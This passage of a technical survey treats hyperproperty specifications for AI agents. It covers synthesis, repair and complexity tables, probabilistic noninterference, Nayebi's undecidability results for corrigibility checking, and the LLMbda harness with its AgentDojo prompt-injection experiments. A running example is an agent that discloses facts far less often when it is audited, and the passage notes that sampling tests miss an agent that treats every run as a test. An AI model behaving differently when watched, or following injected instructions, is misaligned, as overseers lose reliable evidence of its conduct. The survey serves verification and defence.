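|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | realizable | 2 states, 1.4 s | 2 states, 1.3 s |
| … with perfect symmetry | unrealizable, k = 2 | 1.9 s | 2.0 s |
| … with symmetry and a tie-breaking input | realizable | 3 states, 1.7 s | 3 states, 1.6 s |
| … and without unnecessary grants | realizable | 9 states, 1,802.7 s | 5 states, 5.2 s |
| Dining cryptographers | realizable | – | 1 state, 82.4 s |
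| CAP: all three guarantees | unrealizable, k = 2 | 1,823.9 s | – |
| CAP: without partition tolerance | realizable | – | 1 state, 4.4 s |
| CAP: without availability | realizable | 1 state, 1.8 s | 1 state, 1.6 s |
| CAP: without consistency | realizable | – | 1 state, 2.0 s |
| Bus: the input never affects the data sent | unrealizable, k = 2 | 75.2 s | 69.6 s |
| Bus: the input's effect eventually ends | realizable | 8 states, 24.1 s | 8 states, 33.9 s |

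In the mutual exclusion tests, two clients request a shared resource. Every request must eventually lead to a grant, but the clients must never have grants at the same time. Symmetry requires that swapping the requests also swaps the grants. If both clients always make the same requests, swapping them changes nothing, so without the extra input to break the tie, both must get grants at the same time or never.

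The CAP theorem states that no distributed system can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. BoSyHyper confirmed this for a small instance and found a controller for each pair of guarantees, which an earlier technique could not do. The bus protocol is similar to the widely used I2C bus but simpler. It transmits the input, so the input affects the data sent, but an implementation need not store old inputs forever.

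Counterexamples usually needed only two runs. An exception was an encoder that had to map two input bits to two encoded bits so that any two code words differed in both positions. Two inputs could get the codes 00 and 11, but that left no code for a third, so the counterexample needed three runs.

The controllers are tiny, and the type of machine can affect search time more than the specification does. For an encoder with two input bits and three encoded bits, finding a one-state Mealy machine took 1.5 seconds, while the search for a 16-state Moore machine took over an hour.

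### Synthesizing the controller together with its matches

For "for all, exists" formulas, Coenen and colleagues have the solver construct a controller and a strategy together. The strategy reads the inputs on the given runs and chooses the inputs on the matching runs. Because the controller is deterministic, those inputs fully determine the matching runs. The constraints are much as before, but there are now three bounds: the size of the controller, the size of the strategy, and the number of steps the strategy can look ahead.

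The agent from the previous section that reports audits to a colleague by publishing *h* XOR *r* shows what the strategy does. On the third run π″ that GNI requires for π and π′, the strategy can choose the random bit

r_π″ = r_π′ XOR h_π′ XOR h_π

The agent then publishes h_π XOR r_π″, which equals h_π′ XOR r_π′, the value it publishes on π′. The strategy needs one step of lookahead, because in this encoding it would otherwise have to choose its inputs before seeing the current ones.

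Any solution is correct, because the strategy proves that the controller satisfies the formula. Failing to find a solution is inconclusive, even if one keeps increasing the bounds, because for some formulas no fixed lookahead is enough. The problem is easier when the controller is given and the lookahead is fixed, because an algorithm can then decide whether a suitable strategy exists.

For formulas that begin with "exists", the strategy receives no inputs and outputs the required runs. If the formula ends with a single "for all", searching with increasing bounds decides whether it is realizable. If it ends with two or more, the search succeeds whenever a finite controller and suitable finitely described runs exist, but otherwise it may run forever.

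In the experiments by Coenen and colleagues, the tool took 3.4 seconds to find a three-state controller for mutual exclusion with symmetry, together with a one-state strategy. Ruling out unnecessary grants and adding a second hyperproperty increased the time to 840 seconds, although the controller still had only three states. For the dining cryptographers, the solver timed out when it had to find both a controller and a strategy, but when given a controller, it found a one-state strategy in 1.2 seconds.

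BoSyHyper did find a controller for the dining cryptographers, but from a universal formula in which a person had already worked out how the shared bits must change. The two tools and specifications differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, writing out the match by hand is worth trying before using a solver to find it.

The later version of BoSy for HyperQPTL also limits the sizes of the controller and the strategy separately. When Finkbeiner and colleagues tested it on arbiters for three clients, the solver found no solution with three controller states and one strategy state, but it succeeded with two strategy states. The strategy had to mark the deadlines with a sequence that switches between true and false forever, which a machine with one state and no inputs can't produce.

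### Repairing a finite model

If engineers have a finite model, they can look for a controller inside it. *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2019) defines repair as deleting transitions so that the remaining model satisfies the formula. The states and labels stay the same, and every state must keep at least one successor.

Their example is a leak in the conference management system EDAS. Authors saw the status "Pending" until the official notification, but another column showed whether the paper had a place in a conference session. Only accepted papers got one, so authors could infer the decision early. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner replace the rule for this column with a free choice between "Yes" and "No", and require that any two runs that both show "Pending" also show the same session entry. A repair then amounts to a rule for the choice:

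| Rule for showing "Yes" | Accepted paper before notification | Rejected paper before notification | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper has a session | Pending, Yes | Pending, No | yes |
| The authors have been notified and the paper has a session | Pending, No | Pending, No | no |

Deletion can also make a requirement true in a useless way. In an acyclic model, any repair for a universal formula still satisfies it when cut down to a single run. A repair could satisfy the requirement that an agent's conduct not depend on audits by deleting all the audits from the model.

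*Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* prevents this by dividing the plant's transitions into controllable and uncontrollable ones and allowing the controller to restrict only the former. For an agent, the controllable transitions would be its own actions, while audits, requests and presses of the stop button would be uncontrollable.

### A controller that sees too much

The paper's main example is a trusted third party, T, that helps Alice send Bob a message. Bob should receive proof that the message came from Alice, and Alice should receive proof that Bob got it. The formula has the form "exists, for all" and requires that there be a run on which the message and both proofs arrive. On every run where Alice or Bob acts the same way as on that run, whatever the other does, either both proofs or neither must arrive.

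A correct T waits for the message and Alice's proof, forwards the message to Bob, and waits for Bob's proof before it delivers both proofs. If T forwards Alice's proof before it has Bob's, Bob can leave with her proof, and Alice never receives his.

The formula also accepts a strange solution in which Alice sends the message directly to Bob and T then delivers both proofs without having received anything. T can do this because its choices may depend on the full state of the plant. To exclude this solution, the paper adds a condition with two "for all" quantifiers, requiring T to act the same on runs that look the same to it. An agent that must ignore audits needs a similar condition, since a controller chosen state by state can react to any audit recorded in the plant's state.

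A controller that only deletes transitions also has no memory of its own, because its options depend only on the current plant state. If the controller needs memory, the modeller has to add that memory to the plant, for example by making several copies of each state. A tree-shaped plant doesn't need this, because each state already represents a complete history.

### How the plant's shape affects the complexity

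The table shows the complexity of controller synthesis in the size of the plant, for a fixed formula:

| Prefix | Tree | Acyclic plant | Any finite plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "exists" | L | NL | NL |
| Two or more "for all" | NP | NP | NP |
| One "for all", then "exists" | P | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Two or more "for all", then "exists", as in GNI | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |

Every entry is exact, meaning the problem is complete for the class. Problems in L and NL need only logarithmic memory, and NL also allows guesses. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, and for those in NP, a guessed solution can be checked in polynomial time. In Σ₂ᵖ, the check may involve trying all possible replies to the guess.

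For general plants and formulas with one alternation, finding a controller is in the same complexity class as checking a finished model, because an algorithm can try all the possible deletions one after another and reuse its memory. Repairing an acyclic model to satisfy a universal formula is in NL, because keeping a single run is enough, but controller synthesis for universal formulas is NP-complete, because the controller can't delete the environment's moves.

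These are worst-case results. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner report no implementation of the repair method, so the table is of little use for estimating running times on real models.

### Deleting a run can delete a match

Deleting runs can leave others without a match, so the repair algorithm for trees and formulas with one "for all" removes runs repeatedly. It starts with all runs and removes those without a match until every remaining run has a match among those left, possibly itself.

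Suppose an agent's model has four runs, and for every run with an audit there must be one with one audit fewer and the same conduct:

| Run | Audits | Conduct | Match at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | acts | B | removed in round 3 |
| B | 2 | acts | C | removed in round 2 |
| C | 1 | acts | none | removed in round 1 |
| D | 0 | stays idle | not required | stays |

At first only C violates the requirement, but removing C leaves B without a match, and removing B then leaves A without one. If the audits are uncontrollable, a controller can't remove these runs, so this plant has no suitable controller.

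With one "for all" quantifier, a run without a match can't be part of any repair, so the algorithm has no choices to make and finds the largest possible repair. GNI has two "for all" quantifiers, so a missing match concerns a pair of runs. The algorithm must delete one of the two, and deleting either may remove matches that other pairs need. These choices make the problem NP-complete even for trees.

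Engineers should therefore repair a model for all its requirements together. For example, deleting transitions to make the agent stop after a press may remove a run that GNI requires as a match, so engineers must include GNI in the same search or check it again afterwards.

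## Applying the specifications to learned agents

The controllers in the synthesis experiments have only a few states, so an engineer can inspect every transition. Nobody has a comparable state diagram for a language-model agent, which usually picks its words by random sampling. This sampling alone undermines for-all-exists requirements.

### Possible conduct and likely conduct

GNI ignores how likely each run is, so it accepts an agent that discloses a fact with probability 0.9 when nobody is watching and 0.01 when somebody is. If both conditions were equally likely beforehand, a disclosure makes it 99 per cent likely that nobody is watching (0.9 / 0.91), and silence makes it 91 per cent likely that somebody is (0.99 / 1.09).

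The problem is more general for language models. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the usual formula for these probabilities never gives zero. If the software samples from all tokens, every finite text is a possible response to every prompt. GNI then holds for responses of any fixed length, however differently the model behaves under audit. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, the agent is deterministic, and GNI requires identical responses. The verdict can therefore depend on a sampling setting, even if the model stays the same.

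Deleting improbable runs from the model doesn't help, because any long run is improbable. For example, every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Requiring equal probabilities

Probabilistic noninterference compares probabilities directly. Take any history of secret inputs, public inputs and public outputs that can occur. The probability of the next output, given that whole history, must equal its probability given the public part alone. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, write this as

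P( G( P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]) ) ) = 1

The square brackets mean "the history so far". The outer P( … ) = 1 requires the equality to hold at every position of almost every run.

Suppose that each step has an audit with probability ½, independently of the others, and that the disclosing agent responds one step later. The first inner probability is 0.01 after an audited step and 0.9 after an unaudited one. The second inner probability is always 0.455, so the formula is false. If audits were rarer, the second probability would change, but the formula would still be false as long as both kinds of step could occur.

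The model must place each output at least one step after the inputs it may depend on. Otherwise, an agent that copies *h* into *o* within the same step passes, because both inner probabilities are ½ before each step.

Some papers use a weaker definition, which requires only that if two initial states look alike to the public observer, they lead to the same distribution of public runs. Carelli and Finkbeiner point out that secrets arriving later can still leak under this definition. The disclosing agent satisfies it if the initial state contains no information about audits.

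### What algorithms can decide about probabilities

The model for these formulas is a Markov chain, a finite system with a fixed probability for every transition. If some choices are not yet fixed, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and fixing a finite policy for those choices turns it into a Markov chain.

| Logic | Model | Allowed comparisons | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTL, linear fragment | Markov chain | Two probabilities for equality, or one with 1 | polynomial time |
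| DTL, qualitative fragment | Markov chain | A probability with 0 or 1 | decidable, with a tower of exponentials |
| Full DTL | Markov chain | Weighted sums of probabilities with any number | undecidable |
| PHyperLTL | MDP | Probability constraints | undecidable, even with one constraint |

DTL is the logic of Carelli and Finkbeiner. The last row is a result from *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025).

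Probabilistic noninterference is a more demanding requirement than GNI, but it is easier to check in terms of system size because it belongs to the linear fragment. Checking that probabilities are equal reduces to linear algebra, whereas checking GNI requires a search for matching runs and is in PSPACE in the size of the system. The qualitative fragment does not help with the disclosing agent, because it cannot distinguish 0.9 from 0.01, which both lie strictly between 0 and 1.

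Exact equality is too strict for most trained models, since an agent that discloses with probability 0.500 in one condition and 0.501 in the other would fail. Full DTL can allow a difference of up to 0.01, but neither decidable fragment covers such tolerances.

The undecidability proof for full DTL uses a question that an evaluator might well ask. An agent has finitely many hidden states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the latest request. Is there any sequence of requests after which it is in a disclosing state with probability above ½? This is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which no algorithm solves in every case. Carelli and Finkbeiner let the model generate requests at random and express the question as

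P( F( P(d | [l]) > ½ ) ) > 0

where *d* means "the agent is in a disclosing state".

DTL can also condition on everything the environment does during an infinite run. That complete behaviour usually has probability zero, and conditioning on it directly would mean dividing by zero. DTL therefore defines the conditional probability as a limit over longer and longer initial segments of the run. One DTL formula requires that, with probability above 0.1, the environment behaves in a way that makes the agent more than 40 per cent likely to misbehave. Two agents can each misbehave on 6 per cent of runs overall and still differ on this formula. An agent that misbehaves half the time in 12 per cent of environments and never in the others satisfies it. An agent that misbehaves 6 per cent of the time in every environment violates it, because no environment makes misbehaviour more than 40 per cent likely.

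This reading needs care if the environment reacts to the agent. If the overseer presses at every red light, conditioning on "no presses" selects the runs on which the light stayed green, so it doesn't show what would have happened if she had ignored a red light.

### Arbitrary programs and finite horizons

A different kind of undecidability appears when the agent can be any program. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies this case because an attacker might rewrite an agent. He extends the desiderata for a shutdown button to many steps and calls any breach of them a violation. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the probability that a violation ever occurs is above zero.

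The proof takes any program P and constructs an agent that simulates P and otherwise stays idle. If P halts, the agent commits a violation. Deciding whether the agent is safe would therefore decide whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

This argument applies even to requirements that don't compare runs, such as "the agent never does this", one of the simplest LTL formulas, because the difficulty comes from the program's unlimited memory. Synthesis, by contrast, can be undecidable even with a few yes-or-no inputs and outputs, because there are infinitely many candidate controllers.

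Real computers have finite memory, so Nayebi's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an agent running on one. An exact check is still impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and the agent may behave differently on each.

Nayebi extends the result to oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. He uses an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult, to model what such a method can establish. The question stays undecidable when the agent being overseen can consult the same oracle. An overseer with access to answers that the agent lacks might still be able to decide it.

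Nayebi claims that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps, even if the algorithm adds noise to protect private data. He defines "safe" as having zero probability of a violation within those steps. But the algorithm in his proof simulates the agent repeatedly and outputs "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below ¼. With enough samples, it would almost always classify an agent as safe even if the agent commits a violation on one run in ten.

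A better sampling algorithm is unlikely to close this gap. Suppose an agent guesses values for the variables of a logical formula at random and commits a violation if those values make the formula true. Its violation probability is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast randomized test for probability zero would therefore decide satisfiability, which most computer scientists believe no fast randomized algorithm can do.

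Sampling can establish a weaker claim. If an agent commits violations on at least 1 per cent of runs, 299 independent runs will include at least one violation with 95 per cent probability. For a rate of one in a million, reaching the same probability takes about three million runs.

Even this assumes that a tester can recognize a violation. One of Nayebi's conditions forbids any move that increases the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. A record of the actual run doesn't show what would have followed if the agent had done nothing, so the tester also needs a model of that.

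His main proposal is to design the agent so that it needs less checking. The agent has five separate objectives, of which waiting for human approval has the most weight and task success the least. He proves a bound on the probability of failure when a model has learned these objectives imperfectly. Although the abstract refers to mean-squared error, the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee. The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps, it multiplies the error by about 339,000.

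### Training with hyperproperties

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can use a HyperLTL formula as its goal without deciding whether any policy satisfies it. *HypRL* (2025) does this for policies in an MDP. *HyPOLE* (2026) trains teams whose members each see only part of the situation. In one of its examples, a firefighting agent and a medical agent respond to a wildfire, and a "for all, exists" formula lets the medical agent's decisions depend on the firefighter's.

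Both evaluate formulas on finite runs because training produces only finite samples. A high score is therefore evidence that the policy satisfies the formula, whereas a controller from bounded synthesis is proven to satisfy it.

Neither paper involves a language model. A search for papers since 2025 that apply HyperLTL to language-model agents found none, and these two were the closest results. That search didn't cover HyperATL* separately, but an earlier, broader search found no application of either HyperATL* or HyperLTL synthesis to such agents.

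### A theorem about the software around the model

A language-model agent also contains ordinary software, often called a harness, which sends prompts, reads documents and carries out actions. Proofs are more feasible for the harness. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for harnesses. Its programs can send a message to a model, receive a response, work in a temporary copy of the conversation, clear the conversation and run code the model has written.

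Every value has a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and a result inherits the labels of whatever influenced it. A conversation has the labels of all its messages, and so does any response the model gives in it. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the program can check the labels and stop.

Labels are easy to get wrong when a secret leaks through something that didn't happen. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable *rich* starts as true, and the program sets it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the assignment doesn't run, so a system that updates labels only when an assignment runs will treat *rich* as public, although its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, an earlier defence for language-model agents. LLMbda prevents the corresponding leak through conversations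 by stopping any program that tries to add to a public conversation because of a secret.

Their main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. If two inputs differ only in values whose labels hide them from some observer, the theorem guarantees that their distributions of visible results are *compatible*. This means that some distribution with total probability at most 1 gives every result at least as much probability as each of the two does.

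For the disclosing agent, such a distribution would have to assign a probability of at least 0.9 to disclosure and at least 0.99 to silence. These add up to at least 1.89, more than the maximum of 1. The two distributions are therefore incompatible, and no LLMbda program can treat a secret audit flag this way.

"Termination-insensitive" means that the theorem tolerates leaks through whether the program finishes. Consider these probabilities:

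| Secret | Prints 0 | Prints 1 | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rows are compatible because 0.5 for each printed result adds up to exactly 1. Yet any printed result reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between two compatible distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, here 0.5, so if the program always finishes, the distributions must be equal.

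The guarantee covers every program in the language, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. It still depends on several assumptions:

- The model's responses follow a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation. The theorem assumes nothing about which responses are likely, so it also covers a model under an attacker's control.
- Developers label data sources correctly and put checks before all sensitive actions.
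- All tools and data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation, since real tools are outside it.
- The program doesn't "endorse" data, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected even if it does.

A developer could use this to enforce a probabilistic version of the monitoring-flag formula by labelling the flag secret and allowing only actions that don't carry the label. But the theorem, like a proof of GNI for the flag *h*, doesn't cover audits that the model recognizes from the wording of an unlabelled request.

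### The missing model of the agent's choices

Checking a formula, rather than enforcing it in the harness, requires a model of both runs. Macedo and Pacheco note that existing model checkers for these logics take descriptions of automata, circuits or state machines as input. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the code of an agent's tools can't replace such a description. Their example is an email add-on made up of code and written instructions for the language model. The code sends whatever text the language model supplies. In the harmless version, the instructions are to use a fixed template, while in the malicious version they are to copy a password into the message. Both versions have the same code, so analyzing the code alone can't distinguish them.

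Li and colleagues prove a general form of this. If the evidence available before installation is the same for a safe and a leaking add-on, any sound rule based on that evidence must keep checking both at runtime. Their noninterference condition has a tolerance, δ, which is the most that the distribution of outgoing data may change when only the secret changes. For the disclosing agent, the distribution changes by 0.89. They don't claim that their own defence satisfies the condition, and they note that finite samples can't conclusively settle whether the condition holds.

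The LLMbda theorem avoids this objection by allowing any distribution of responses, so nobody has to model the agent's choices. But the harness blocks some legitimate tasks, such as a user's request to pay a bill described in a file, because the payment has to depend on untrusted data.

### Running an agent under two conditions

Experiments with paired conditions need no model of the agent's choices either. Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The first condition had 16 tasks with clean data. In the second, they combined each task with nine attacks, which placed malicious instructions in the data the agent would read. They ran everything three times with each of three models:

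| Model | Tasks completed, clean data | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 281 of 432 (65%) | 430 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 274 of 432 (63%) | 432 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 257 of 432 (59%) | 432 of 432 |

In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file, so these cases don't contradict the theorem. Without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 again resisted every attack, but they completed fewer tasks on clean data (30 and 26 of 48, respectively). About two-thirds of the combinations were easy to resist because the attack needed tools that the agent's plan for the task would never use.

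The last column estimates the probability of a single-run property, "the attacker's goal never comes about". The other two columns estimate both sides of an equation between probabilities:

P(F t | injected text) = P(F t | clean data)

where *t* means that the agent has completed the task. The results don't settle whether the equation holds for any of the models. For GPT-5.2, the 95 per cent margins are 18.9 percentage points on clean data and 6.7 under attack, so the ten-point drop could be due to chance. Equal averages could also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

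Like any finite test, such runs can't refute GNI. They also can't establish probabilistic noninterference, which requires equal probabilities after every possible history, because the experiment covers only 144 combinations of task and attack.

Randori's two conditions differ in what the data contains, but the same design would work for audits if the experimenter varied only the signs of an audit. In 20 runs per condition, the disclosing agent would disclose about 18 times when unwatched and probably never when watched. By contrast, an experiment would need about 39,000 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 50 and 51 per cent. Even a large experiment would miss the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour if the agent took both conditions for a test, because it would then behave as if watched in both.
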